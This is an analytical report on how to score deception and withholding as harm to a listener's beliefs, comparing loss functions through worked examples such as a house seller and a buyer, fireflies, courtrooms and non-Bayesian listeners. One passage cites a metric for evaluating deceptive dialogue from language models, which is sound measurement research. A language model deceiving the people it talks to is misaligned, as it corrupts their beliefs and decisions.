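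To rule out such cases, Sobel either restricts what the listener wants or strengthens the definition. Under the restriction, each state has exactly one right action, and every other action is worth nothing to the listener. A deceptive message then never leaves the listener better off than the alternative message would have. Luca's insurance violates this condition because it is useful in two states.

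In the second approach, the message has to be strongly deceptive, meaning that another message would have moved the listener from b(m) straight towards the truth:

b(n) = w × b(m) + (1 − w) × (certainty of the true state)

A strongly deceptive message that changes which action looks best damages the listener whatever his preferences are. More weight on the true state can only improve the payoff, in that state, of the action he picks. Conversely, a message that would do damage under every possible set of preferences must be strongly deceptive. When there are only two states, every deceptive message is strongly deceptive, so if Sam's August remark leads Luca to bid when he otherwise wouldn't have, it damages him. In equilibrium, a speaker who wants exactly what the listener wants never sends a damaging message.

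These definitions fit the harm score fairly well if the baseline is the belief after n. With log loss, every deceptive message has a positive score, because it lowers the probability the listener gives to the truth. With Brier loss, only strongly deceptive messages are guaranteed to have a positive score.

The fireflies show that damage can also occur without deception. At the equilibrium where every predator flashes, a predator's only alternative is to stay dark, which would make the male certain that the patch was empty. No available message would make him more confident that a predator is there than her flash does, so her flash is not deceptive by the mixing test. It is still damaging, because a male who saw no flash would have flown on and lived.

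### Keeping someone in the dark

Philosophers have long argued about omissions without using scoring rules. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, keeps the traditional definition of deception, which requires a false belief, and treats withholding information and preventing people from acquiring true beliefs as separate from deception. Mahon, in *Secrets vs. Lies*, agrees that keeping a secret is not deception. To illustrate the difference, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts not knowing the capital of Estonia with believing that it is Riga.

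Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan took a broader view in 1977. They defined positive deception as giving someone a false belief or keeping one going, and negative deception as making someone lose a true belief or miss out on one. A person can do each of these four things by acting or by failing to act, which makes eight kinds of deception. They ranked the failure to add to someone's true beliefs as the least bad, but still counted it as deception. They admitted that Augustine and Aquinas had described the same thing without calling it deception.

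Suppose Luca doesn't ask about January, Sam doesn't mention it, and Luca's belief stays at 40%. Carson and Mahon would say that Sam has kept him in the dark, which agrees with the score of zero Sam gets when we compare Luca's belief with his prior. Chisholm and Feehan would call it negative deception by omission, which agrees with the +0.36 Sam gets when we compare Luca's belief with the one he would have had if Sam had owned up.

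However, the prior is a poor fit even for the narrower view. Suppose Luca already thinks the risk is only 10%, and a plumber is about to tell him about the flooding. Sam warns him that the plumber exaggerates, so Luca ignores the plumber and stays at 10%. Many definitions of deception, including one of Carson's, cover causing someone to persist in a false belief. But Luca's belief hasn't changed, so the harm measured against the prior is zero. A better baseline is the belief Luca would have reached if Sam had said nothing. If that belief is 90%, the harm is +0.80. This baseline counts the harm of blocking information, but doesn't penalize people who merely fail to volunteer it.

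Expressing beliefs as probabilities also blurs the line between ignorance and error. It is unclear whether someone who gives the truth a 40% chance is ignorant of it or mistaken about it. Fallis (2020), in *Shedding Light on Keeping People in the Dark*, defines keeping someone in the dark as intentionally causing them not to have a true belief, and extends the idea to degrees of belief. Mahon reports that Fallis reserves the word "deception" for positive deception but considers leaving someone ignorant arguably just as wrong. If that is right, whether we class the listener as ignorant or mistaken matters less than it seems to.

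Mahon objects that Fallis can't distinguish between someone with an inoperable tumour who doesn't mention it to a stranger on a plane and someone who hides it from their own children. Mahon thinks the difference is relevance. You are keeping a secret if you withhold something you believe matters to the purpose of the conversation, and only being reticent if it doesn't matter. He thinks keeping a secret needs a justification, though a weaker one than lying does, while reticence needs none.

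Carson's *Lying and Deception* (2010) makes an exception for people with a duty to speak. If a tax adviser knows of a large exemption and doesn't mention it, Carson says, she deceives her client, who wrongly believes there is no way to save more. Mahon, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, isn't sure that the client's expectation is enough to show that she intended to deceive. The harm score doesn't depend on her intention, so it can count this case as deception, as Carson does. If the client takes her silence to mean that no exemption exists, his belief becomes less accurate, and the score is positive even when the comparison is with his prior belief.

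These distinctions suggest that one could avoid demanding endless disclosure by limiting the alternative messages to what the listener asked, or what the speaker's role obliges them to say. The tax adviser would then have to mention the exemption, but the stranger on the plane could keep quiet. American consumer law is also selective. According to Sobel, the Federal Trade Commission's guidelines count an omission as deceptive only if it misleads a consumer who acts reasonably and has a material effect. Someone has to decide what was relevant before computing such a score, so part of the judgement lies in choosing the messages rather than in the score itself. That drawback seems acceptable, since *Lying and omissions* (2018) argues that half-truths and other deceptive omissions can be as common and as dangerous as outright lies.

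### One remark, a conversation or a habit

Sam might mislead Luca with one remark and correct him with the next. If Sam cites the August inspection and then admits that the basement floods in January, Luca's confidence that it floods might fall from 40% to 25% and then rise to 90%. The two remarks score +0.20 and −0.55, for a total of −0.35. Only the total matters if Luca can't act until they have finished talking, but it doesn't show the harm done by the first remark if he made an offer before hearing the second.

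Individual scores can also depend on the order of the remarks. Fallis and Lewis mention that two pieces of evidence can each mislead on their own but help when taken together. Suppose the stream behind Sam's house has a 40% chance of flooding both his basement and his neighbour's, and a 20% chance each of flooding only Sam's, only the neighbour's, or neither. Luca therefore gives Sam's basement a 60% chance of flooding. Hearing truthfully that the neighbour's basement never floods would lower this to 50%, and so would hearing truthfully that the stream gets into exactly one of the two basements. Once he has heard both remarks, he knows that Sam's basement floods. Whichever remark he hears first scores +0.09, and the other scores −0.25.

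One proposal deals with such combinations by imagining an all-knowing observer. A police officer questions a suspect and has to convict him or let him go. The observer wants the officer to get it right, knows whether the suspect is guilty, and can predict how she will react to everything the suspect says and does. Any set of the officer's observations is deceptive if the observer would prefer her to decide with that set wiped from her memory.

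The observer would leave both remarks about the stream in place, since together they lead Luca to the truth. She can also find that two remarks are deceptive together when neither is deceptive alone. Suppose Luca bids on any house whose flood risk he puts below a third, and Sam makes two reassuring remarks, each of which halves the odds of flooding in Luca's mind. His probability falls from 40% to 25% and then to 14%. Erasing either remark leaves him at 25%, so he still bids. Erasing both returns him to 40%, so he doesn't. A harm score would count each remark separately, because removing either one lowers his Brier loss by 0.17.

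Like comparison with the prior, the observer's test is lenient towards withholding, because she has nothing to erase when a speaker leaves something out. The test also depends on the listener's quirks. If the officer has happened to see several guilty suspects yawn, an innocent man's yawn can count as deceptive. And because the observer knows the truth in each case, she would erase the honest neighbour's remark about August as readily as Sam's. If she had to decide before learning the truth, she would never erase a message to a listener who reads the speaker correctly, because no such message makes that listener's beliefs worse on average.

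Scoring a speaker's whole policy avoids blaming people for bad luck, and Fallis and Lewis point out that a signal misleads only in the context of a full strategy. But an average can hide a rare deception. Suppose a seller tells 99 buyers the truth but persuades the hundredth that the chance their house floods is 10% rather than 40%, when it does flood. The hundredth buyer's score is +0.45, yet the seller's average is −0.23, almost the same as an honest seller's −0.24. By Sobel's standard, that one message is enough to make the strategy deceptive. Researchers should therefore report how often individual scores are positive, and how large they get, alongside the average.

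## Which loss function fits?

When there are only two states, the Brier loss and the log loss always agree on whether a single message did harm, because both fall exactly when the listener gives the truth more probability. They can still disagree about averages, as in the case of the innocent defendants. With three or more states, they can also disagree about a single message, as in the case of the rare predatory firefly. Anyone who scores more than a yes-or-no belief therefore has to choose between them or use another loss function.

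### A falsehood can gain while the listener learns

Skyrms's test doesn't use a loss function. Under this test, a message is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. The second half of the test fails in Fallis and Lewis's three-cup shell game. Finding the third cup empty moves your probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), so by Skyrms's test you have been misled, although you have only ruled out a falsehood.

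The test has stranger consequences. Suppose the first state is true and some evidence moves you from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). That evidence counts as misleading because the second state gained. If later evidence moves you straight back, it also counts as misleading, since the third state gained. If the later evidence moves you to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) instead, it is still misleading, but the two steps together are not, because the true state gained and both false ones lost. A loss function can't produce these results, because a step and its reversal always have opposite harm scores, and the scores of successive steps add up to the score of the whole.

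Fallis and Lewis point out that Skyrms already had a suitable loss function, because he measured information by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Measured from the truth, this divergence is the log loss. Under this loss, a message would mislead only if it made the true state less probable.

The usual candidates with several states are

Brier loss = (1 − b)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of the false states

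log loss = −ln b

spherical loss = 1 − b / √(the sum of all the squared probabilities)

where b is the probability of the true state. (With two states, this Brier loss is double the single squared term used elsewhere.) The spherical loss has a geometric meaning. If you draw the listener's belief and the truth as arrows from the same point, it depends only on the angle between them. All three are strictly proper, and all three fall in the shell game.

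### Ruling out condensation

Suppose water gets into Sam's basement from a stream. Luca assigns a 10% probability to the stream, 80% to a leaking pipe and 10% to condensation. Sam truthfully shows him that it isn't condensation, which gives Luca no reason to favor either of the other two causes. His probabilities become 11.1%, 88.9% and 0%. His Brier loss rises from 1.46 to 1.58, even though he only ruled out a false explanation, while his log loss falls from 2.30 to 2.20.

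The table gives the harm score for this change and three others. The first state is always the true one.

| Change in belief | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0) | −0.167 | −0.405 | −0.130 |
| (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) to (0.11, 0.89, 0) | +0.120 | −0.105 | −0.001 |
| (0.10, 0.45, 0.45) to (0.10, 0.90, 0) | +0.405 | 0 | +0.045 |
| (0.60, 0.36, 0.04) to (0.62, 0.38, 0) | −0.002 | −0.033 | +0.003 |

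Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, use cases like the second row to argue that the Brier loss doesn't measure inaccuracy. They propose a principle called Elimination, under which your beliefs become more accurate when you rule out a false state and keep the remaining probabilities in the same ratios. They argue that much of science works by ruling things out, and that the Brier loss can treat this as a long decline in accuracy. For example, a detective might have ten innocent suspects and one guilty one, and start out thinking each innocent suspect three times as likely to be guilty as the real culprit. As she clears the innocent suspects one at a time, her Brier loss rises from 1.03 to 1.125, and it drops to zero only when she clears the last.

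The problem arises when the listener initially thinks the truth is unlikely. If there are two equally likely falsehoods, ruling one out raises the Brier loss only if the listener initially gave the truth a probability below about 15%. A detective who began by suspecting everyone equally would avoid the problem, but Lewis and Fallis reply that one piece of misleading evidence could bring it back.

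These problems arise in scoring single messages, where an honest remark from Sam would count as harm. They don't affect averages over a whole policy if the listener reads the speaker correctly. For example, if Luca's probabilities match the frequencies and sellers always reveal whether condensation is to blame, his expected Brier loss falls from 0.34 to 0.18.

The Brier loss adds up Luca's losses on three yes-or-no questions. His loss falls by 0.02 on whether it's the stream and by 0.01 on whether it's condensation, but rises by 0.15 on whether it's the pipe, so the total rises. If he would pay for a plumber once he was 85% sure it was the pipe, Sam's true remark has cost him a plumber's bill. The rise therefore isn't absurd as a measure of what happened to Luca, though it would be a poor reason to accuse Sam of anything.

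The log loss avoids this problem only if the cause is treated as a single question with three possible answers. If a researcher asks about each cause separately and adds up the log losses, Luca's total rises from 4.02 to 4.39. Lewis and Fallis prove that this happens with any continuous, strictly proper loss that adds up separate questions and treats truth and falsehood symmetrically. Whether Sam's remark counts as harmful can therefore depend on whether the researcher asks one question or three.

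### Ratios or differences

Elimination assumes that evidence is neutral between two states if it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. In *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, Park asks why we shouldn't instead compare how many percentage points each state gains or loses. The stream gained one point and the pipe gained nine, so on that view the evidence favoured the pipe, and we should expect Luca's beliefs to get worse.

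Park replaces the ratio principle with one about differences. If no false state gains more percentage points than the truth, the listener's beliefs shouldn't get worse. The Brier and log losses satisfy this principle, but the spherical loss doesn't. In the last row of the table, the truth and one falsehood each gain two points and the other falsehood drops to zero, yet the spherical loss goes up. Of the three losses, only the log loss satisfies both principles.

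Park also argues against ratios. Someone draws a card, and you hold a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning. You are interested in the state "the card is a heart and my ticket wins", which is true. You then learn that the card isn't black, so every remaining state doubles in probability. By the ratio test, the news supports your unlikely conjunction as much as it supports "the card is a diamond". Park finds this counterintuitive, because the conjunction claims so much more. The Brier loss reflects the difference, rising from 1.37 to 1.49 when the ticket has a 1% chance of winning but falling from 1.09 to 0.88 when it has a 50% chance.

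The argument gives some reason to doubt that ratios are the only acceptable way to compare changes in belief, but it is less persuasive as a guide to scoring deception. If someone truthfully tells you that the card isn't black, you would not complain about the effect on your beliefs, however improbable the ticket.

### Falsehoods that are nearly true

In *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, Dunn (2018) defends the Brier loss in a different way. Some false states are closer to the truth than others, and ruling out a close one can do damage. In Dunn's example, a house is on the flood plain, its wiring is unsafe and its roof leaks. Luca gives an 80% chance that the house is off the flood plain with unsafe wiring and a leaky roof, which is false but gets two of the three facts right. He gives a 19% chance that it is on the flood plain with safe wiring and a sound roof, and splits the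 last 1% evenly among the other three combinations on the flood plain.

Now he learns, truthfully, that the house is on the flood plain. That corrects one belief, but his confidence that the wiring is unsafe falls from 81% to 3%, and so does his confidence that the roof leaks. His probability for the true combination of the three facts still rises from 0.3% to 1.7%, so the log loss over all the combinations falls from 5.70 to 4.09. But if we score the three facts separately, his log loss rises from 2.04 to 6.80 and his Brier loss (with one squared term per fact) rises from 0.71 to 1.87.

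The Brier loss over the combinations also rises, but partly by luck. It would rise by the same amount if the wiring were sound and only the roof leaked, even though the news would then lower the Brier loss over the three separate facts from 1.33 to 0.94. Dunn concludes that what matters is scoring the facts people care about, each with a weight. Almost any strictly proper loss works for the individual facts.

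Lewis and Fallis accept that closeness to the truth can matter more than accuracy. But they say that Elimination concerns only accuracy, and that in many cases no falsehood is closer to the truth than another. A detective with three suspects is no nearer the truth in suspecting Dick than in suspecting Harry if both are innocent. Dunn replies that even then it is bad to concentrate belief in one falsehood. Lewis and Fallis agree if belief in the truth does not increase, as in the third row of the table, but think that a proportional increase in that belief makes up for the harm.

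The philosopher Graham Oddie has argued that no proper loss can adequately account for how close a false possibility is to the truth. For example, a forecaster might split her belief equally between "rain only", "wind only" and "neither" on a night that will be both rainy and windy. If she moved it all to "rain only", which is as close to the truth as any of the three, Oddie would count that as no loss of accuracy. But her Brier loss over the two facts rises from 0.89 to 1. Dunn accepts this result, because the forecaster has become certain of something false. That seems right for deception as well, since a speaker who makes a confused listener sure of a half-truth has not obviously helped him.

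### Who chooses the questions

Weights create a new problem, because they can reverse the score. Dunn imagines a forecaster who gives 10% to rain and wind together, which is what will happen, and 30% each to rain only, wind only and neither. She then rules out "neither". Her probabilities for rain and for wind each rise from 40% to 57%, so she has improved on both questions. But suppose she cares about whether rain and wind go together, meaning that both happen or neither does. This is true, but her probability for it falls from 40% to 14%.

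A strictly proper loss can still be useless as a measure of how accurate someone is. Lewis and Fallis describe one such loss, a weighted Brier loss in which the belief that squirrels eat nuts counts a million times as much as any other.

Dunn would let the interests of the believer or the scorer fix the weights. In cases of deception, those interests may differ, and the speaker also has a stake in the weights. Suppose Sam truthfully raises Luca's confidence in the new roof from 50% to 95% and then makes the August remark about the basement. With equal weights, his total is −0.2475 + 0.2025 = −0.045, a net benefit to Luca. If the basement counts double, his total is about +0.16, a net harm. Sam would therefore prefer equal weights. He would also benefit if the score included more questions on which he had informed Luca truthfully, such as questions about the neighbours.

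The belief misalignment metric in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* tracks features that the listener cares about. That is a sensible default, but a skilled deceiver may be able to change what the listener cares about. Whoever sets the questions should write them before seeing the conversation and base them on what the listener needed to know for the decision at hand.

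### Infinite penalties and scattered errors

A drawback of the log loss is that it is infinite when a listener gives the truth a 0% chance, which makes any average that includes it infinite too. People who put 0% on a questionnaire seldom mean that they are certain. Suppose ten buyers visit houses that flood, and each initially gives flooding a 40% chance. A seller raises nine of them to 60% and lowers the tenth to 0%. The average harm is −0.12 by the Brier loss and infinite by the log loss.

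A researcher can round the zero up to a small number, but the result depends heavily on which number they choose. Rounding up to 2% gives an average harm of −0.07, while rounding up to 0.1% gives +0.23. The rounded score is still proper, but not strictly proper, because it gives the same score to any two beliefs below the cut-off. Anyone who reports a log score should state the cut-off and check that the conclusion holds with a different one.

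The log loss's other feature is that it depends only on the probability of the true state. Luca might give the stream 10% and spread the other 90% evenly over nine other causes, or he might put the whole 90% on the pipe. His log loss is 2.30 either way, but his Brier loss is 0.90 in the first case and 1.62 in the second. So if a buyer has no idea where the water comes from, and Sam makes him confident that it's the pipe without changing his 10% for the stream, the log loss measures no harm. Brian Knab and Miriam Schoenfield have defended this property as a feature of accuracy. It looks like a mistake in a measure of deception, because most philosophers have used the difference between being ignorant and being wrong to separate deceiving people from keeping them ignorant.

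Sobel's mixture test shares the log loss's verdict on condensation. Suppose Sam could have ruled out condensation but sent a message that left Luca at (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). That belief is a mixture of the belief he could have had and a completely wrong one:

(0.1, 0.8, 0.1) = 0.9 × (1/9, 8/9, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 0, 1)

So Sam's message was deceptive. Compared with the better message, it has a log harm of +0.105 and a Brier harm of −0.12.

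The log loss can rise even when a message isn't deceptive in Sobel's sense. Suppose one message would leave Luca at (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and Sam's leaves him at (0.4, 0.6, 0). The harm is then +0.22 in log loss and +0.30 in Brier loss. If those are the only two messages, Sam's isn't deceptive by Sobel's test, because it reduces the probability of condensation (0.1 to 0) by a larger share than the probability of the truth (0.5 to 0.4).

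### What absolute distance rewards

The plain distance between a belief and the truth is easier to explain than a squared distance, and it never becomes infinite. It is also improper, as Luca's incentive to hide his doubts showed. The consequences for a harm score are worse than they may sound. Suppose 70% of the houses on a street are dry, a buyer knows this, and every seller on the street persuades him that the house on offer is certainly dry:

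| House | Share of cases | Absolute harm | Brier harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 70% | −0.30 | −0.09 |
| Floods | 30% | +0.30 | +0.51 |
| Average | | −0.12 | +0.09 |

The buyer's expected absolute error falls from 0.42 to 0.30, so these sellers seem to have helped him. But his Brier loss rises from 0.21 to 0.30, because he has replaced a true belief about the street with a certainty that is wrong three times in ten.

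The choice of loss function matters most when the speaker is uncertain. Suppose a surveyor and her client both think a house is 70% likely to be dry. If the surveyor is scored by the client's absolute error, she expects to do better by feigning certainty that it's dry. When the speaker knows the truth, absolute error gives the right sign for any single yes-or-no question, because every reasonable loss falls as the listener becomes surer of the truth. But the average over many cases can still have the wrong sign. Even if each seller on the street knows whether his own house floods, the overall sign in the table is wrong.

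This problem doesn't affect a listener who interprets the messages correctly. With two states, his expected absolute error is exactly twice his expected Brier loss, so the two averages have the same sign. Absolute distance goes wrong only for listeners who are overconfident or underconfident, but that includes most of the people a deceiver would want to talk to.

Absolute error can go wrong in another way when there are several states. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, imagines drawing one ball from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue one. Whichever ball is drawn, someone who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3, while someone who gives each colour a probability of zero has a total of only 1. A speaker would therefore get credit for talking a listener out of every possibility in turn. Squaring the gaps and taking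 the square root of their total in each case doesn't help, because that loss is also improper.

### Losses built from decisions

Levinstein argues that the right proper loss depends on what the listener will use the belief for. Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Being caught without one in the rain would be 3 units worse for her than taking it, and carrying it on a dry day would be 2 units worse than leaving it at home. She should take it if she thinks rain is more than 2/5 likely. For this decision, it matters only whether her probability is above 2/5, so 41% is as good as 99%.

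In general, let t be the probability of flooding at which a buyer is indifferent between bidding and walking away. A buyer with belief b bids if b is at or below t and walks away if b is above it. Scale the losses so that a buyer who bids loses 1 − t if the house floods, a buyer who walks away loses t if it's dry, and otherwise the buyer loses nothing. This loss is proper but not strictly proper, because changing b without crossing t doesn't change the loss.

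Mark Schervish showed in 1989 what happens if nobody knows t. Give each possible threshold a weight m(t), which combines how likely the listener is to face it with how much would be at stake, and add up the losses:

loss if it floods = ∫ (1 − t) m(t) dt, from b to 1

loss if it's dry = ∫ t m(t) dt, from 0 to b

The result is always a proper loss, and almost every proper loss for a yes-or-no question comes from some choice of m. No choice of m gives absolute distance, because it is improper. If m(t) is 2 everywhere, the integrals are (1 − b)² and b², which is the Brier loss. If m(t) is 1 / (t(1 − t)), the integrals are −ln b and −ln(1 − b), which is the log loss. This weight is very large near 0 and 1, where a listener is deciding about rare disasters or near-certainties. The spherical loss puts the most weight around 1/2.

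The August remark, for example, took Luca from 40% to 25%, which changes the decision of any buyer whose threshold lies between those two numbers. Adding up 2(1 − t) from 0.25 to 0.40 gives 0.2025, the Brier harm calculated at the start. Adding up 1/t over the same range gives the log harm of 0.47. The two scores cover the same buyers and differ only in the weight given to each.

Levinstein doubts that any standard loss fits real life exactly. You would pay much more for insurance if the chance of your house burning down this year were 1% rather than 0.01%, so the log loss is roughly right there. But one in a million and one in ten million are the same for practical purposes, and the log loss gives that gap as much weight as the gap between 1% and 10%.

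### When the decision is known

If the decision is known, the natural loss is the one set by the listener's own threshold. With Luca's threshold of a third, the harm from the August remark is 2/3 on the scaled version of his payoffs. If the remark had instead moved his belief from 25% to 10%, the harm would have been zero, because he would have bid anyway, although his Brier loss would have risen by about 0.25. The prosecutor's investigation lowered the judge's Brier loss by 0.06, but it scores zero at her threshold of one half because it left the total number of wrong verdicts unchanged.

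Researchers often choose a threshold without noticing. If they ask Luca whether he thinks the basement floods, he will answer "no" at both 40% and 25%, so the remark that lowered his belief from one to the other will seem harmless. Counting right answers sets the threshold at one half, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to check 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy, the share of right answers, was the most common way of judging yes-or-no predictions at two of the conferences, and few papers used the Brier or log loss. They argue that accuracy rarely fits how people will use a prediction, since wrongly jailing someone and wrongly releasing someone are seldom equally bad.

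In practice, the threshold is usually known only roughly. Flores and colleagues agree with other researchers that the Brier loss gives weight to thresholds no doctor would consider, so they average only over the plausible range, such as 5% to 20% for a biopsy decision. For houses, if every serious buyer walks away from a flood risk above 20%, the August remark does no harm by this measure, because they wouldn't bid at either 40% or 25%. If the buyers' thresholds all lie between 25% and 40%, the remark changes every buyer's decision for the worse.

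### When nobody knows the decision

A single average can hide harm to particular people. Nora, who dropped to 10% whenever a seller cited the August inspection, still gained 0.072 from the sellers by the Brier loss. Here is what they do to her expected loss at various thresholds:

| Nora bids if the risk is below | Average harm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0 |
| 15% | +0.08 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 35% | −0.08 |
| 50% | −0.10 |

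If Nora bids only when she thinks the chance of flooding is below 15%, the sellers harm her. She would have bid on none of the houses before they spoke, but now she bids on 80 out of 100, and 20 of those flood. Less cautious buyers with the same beliefs benefit, and the Brier loss averages over both groups.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for a forecaster who issues a long series of yes-or-no forecasts to people with unknown aims. Forecasts that do well under one scoring rule, such as the Brier rule, may not be good for everyone who acts on them. The paper proposes scoring the forecaster by the largest regret under any bounded scoring rule, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best single forecast they could have repeated throughout. Under a proper rule, that forecast is the overall frequency, so if the listener's prior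 matches the frequency, the regret per case equals the average harm as defined in this report.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that everyone who relies on the forecasts has low regret if and only if this worst case is low. Their method keeps total regret from growing faster than the square root of the number of forecasts, so the average regret shrinks towards zero. Full calibration would also protect everyone, but it isn't necessary and provably takes longer to achieve.

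Schervish's result makes it unnecessary to try every scoring rule. A policy that does no average harm at any threshold also does none on average under any proper loss, so a table like Nora's is enough if its thresholds are spaced finely enough. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) uses a related shortcut, checking only a narrow family of scoring rules. In that paper, a calibration measure is decision-theoretic if a low value guarantees low regret for anyone who acts on the forecasts.

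All of these compare the listener with someone who never hears the messages. Wu also considers swap regret, which compares what people did with the best rule for replacing each of their actions with another. If Nora's threshold is 15%, she would do better to replace "bid" with "walk away" whenever she heard about August. Swap regret is closer to the misreading cost than to the harm score, because it compares what she did with what she could have done after hearing the same messages.

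The worst case is a strict standard. Nearly any real listener misreads something, so there will usually be some threshold at which an honest speaker does harm. This standard suits Sam less well than it suits a speaker with a very large and varied audience, where some listener probably has that threshold.

### Choosing a loss

The Brier loss is the best default for a single yes-or-no question when no specific decision is in view. It penalizes groundless certainty, and because it is bounded, one extreme answer can't dominate the rest. If the listener's decision is known, the harm at the probability threshold for that decision is more informative. If the decision is known only roughly, an average over a range of thresholds is better.

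The log loss is the better choice when small probabilities matter, for example if a speaker persuades someone that a one-in-a-hundred danger is one in a million. It also suits judging a single message that rules something out, as long as the states form one question. The Brier loss is more sensitive to the opposite problem, where a speaker has made an ignorant listener confidently wrong. The spherical loss can serve as a check on both. Absolute distance is safe only for single messages about a yes-or-no question whose answer the scorer knows, and even there its only advantage is simplicity.

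## What goes wrong when the listener does not follow Bayes' rule?

The buyer who saw one pass out of five tests reasoned well from a wrong assumption about the seller. Other listeners have all the facts they need but combine them badly and reach the wrong probability. They may count one fact several times, ignore how common something is, change their beliefs too little, or react to the wording and order of the facts. The proof that no disclosure policy does worse than silence assumes that listeners update correctly, so it does not cover these people. A speaker can make their beliefs worse on average without hiding or distorting anything.

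### One study, five headlines

Suppose a new drug is equally likely to work or not. A study comes out positive with probability 2/3 if the drug works and 1/3 if it doesn't, so a positive result doubles the odds that it works. Five news outlets report the result accurately, whichever way it goes, and all of them name the study. After a positive result, a careful reader raises the probability that the drug works from 50% to 67%. A reader who treats the five reports as five separate studies doubles the odds five times, to 32 to 1, and ends up at 97%.

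Two thirds of the drugs with a positive study do work, so this reader's expected Brier loss is

2/3 × (0.97 − 1)² + 1/3 × 0.97² = 0.31

The listener's squared error was 0.25 before he read a newspaper. A negative result misleads him as much as a positive one, in the opposite direction, so the average harm over the whole policy is +0.064. Reading the study correctly would have lowered his error by 0.028, but misreading it leaves his error 0.092 higher than a correct reading would. His log loss also rises, from 0.69 to 1.19.

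Two reports would have done no harm, because they take the reader only to 80%. The harm begins with the third. If we score the outlets one at a time, the first gets −0.028, the second gets +0.018, and the other three also get positive scores, although all five printed the same true story. Using full disclosure as the baseline doesn't help either. The outlets withheld nothing, so the measured harm is zero, even though the reader is worse informed than when he started.

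This error is called correlation neglect. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, describe it as applying Bayes' rule while treating related messages as independent. It is therefore similar to misjudging the speaker's policy, although here nobody selected anything and every outlet said where the result came from. They also cite a proof by Levy, de Barreda and Razin that a speaker who can send such a listener enough related messages can get close to his preferred outcome.

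The opposite habit is to work out a belief from each report separately and then average the results. A reader who does this reaches 67%, which is correct when all five outlets cover the same study. But he would also reach 67% if they had covered five independent studies, all positive, although the right answer would then be 97%.

### A listener who moves too little

Luca again thinks there is a 40% chance that a basement floods. A surveyor takes a damp reading that justifies a belief of 80%. This time Luca moves only half as far as he should. If the surveyor honestly says "80%", Luca goes to 60%. If the surveyor says the basement certainly floods, Luca goes to 70%, halfway from 40% to 100%.

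Among houses with this reading, Luca's expected Brier loss would be 0.32 if he stayed at 40%. It is 0.20 after the honest report and 0.17 after the exaggeration. The harm scores are −0.12 and −0.15, so the surveyor gets a better score for lying. Judging the harm by the speaker's own probabilities gives the same scores, because the surveyor's probability is 80%.

Listeners who move only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior respond to how a speaker divides up the evidence. Suppose a judge starts out 30% sure of guilt, moves halfway to the posterior each time she hears evidence, and convicts only if she is at least 90% sure. One conclusive proof of guilt takes her to 65%, a second to 82.5%, and a third to 91%, so she convicts. If the prosecutor had presented all three together, the judge would have stopped at 65% and not convicted.

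Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study listeners who under-react in this way. They show that in many standard settings the speaker gains by releasing information in steps, which never helps against a listener who follows Bayes' rule. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) likewise argues that gradual disclosure matters most when the listener isn't Bayesian. Anyone scoring the deception of such a listener should therefore keep the timing of the messages the same as in real use.

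### Persuading people who make mistakes

De Clippel and Zhang ask how a speaker who reasons correctly should persuade a listener who doesn't. They begin by noticing that many errors have a common structure. For a given prior, the listener's belief depends only on what the right belief would have been:

b(m) = D(q(m))

They call D a distortion function. For a listener who under-reacts, D(q) = χp + (1 − χ)q, where χ is the weight she leaves on her prior p. Another example is a rule the economist David Grether proposed in 1980:

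b(s) is proportional to P(m | s)^β × P(s)^α

When α and β both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. If α is below 1, the listener neglects base rates. She reads too little into the message if β is below 1 and too much if it is above 1. The reader of the five headlines has an α of 1 and a β of 5. But correlation neglect in general doesn't fit this scheme, because the size of the error depends on how closely the messages are related.

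The right beliefs still average to the prior, however the listener distorts them. The speaker can therefore plan as before, choosing a set of right beliefs and working out how the listener will act on the distorted version of each. He then graphs his payoff against the right belief and finds the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. The height of that curve at the prior is the best average payoff he can get.

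We can apply this to the courtroom, where 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts at 50% or more. In each row, the prosecutor has designed the investigation that wins the most convictions from that particular judge:

| Judge | Convicted | Wrong verdicts | Average Brier harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 60% | 30% | −0.060 |
| Neglects base rates (α = 1/2) | 76% | 46% | −0.020 |
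| Moves 80% of the way (χ = 0.2) | 55% | 25% | −0.072 |

Without an investigation, all three judges would acquit everybody and get 30% of verdicts wrong. With one, the judge who neglects base rates gets 46% wrong, even though her Brier loss falls. This can't happen to a judge who follows Bayes' rule, because messages never raise that judge's expected loss under any proper rule, including the one set by the judge's own threshold for convicting. The judge who neglects base rates would also raise her probability of guilt from 30% to 40% after a report that contained no information, a harm of +0.009 compared with no report.

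The judge who under-reacts ends up with better beliefs and verdicts than the one who follows Bayes' rule. Evidence that only just persuades a Bayesian judge doesn't persuade her, so the prosecutor has to investigate more carefully. De Clippel and Zhang find that a buyer with a bias against a product can also end up better off than a rational buyer, because the seller can persuade her only by recommending the product when it suits her well.

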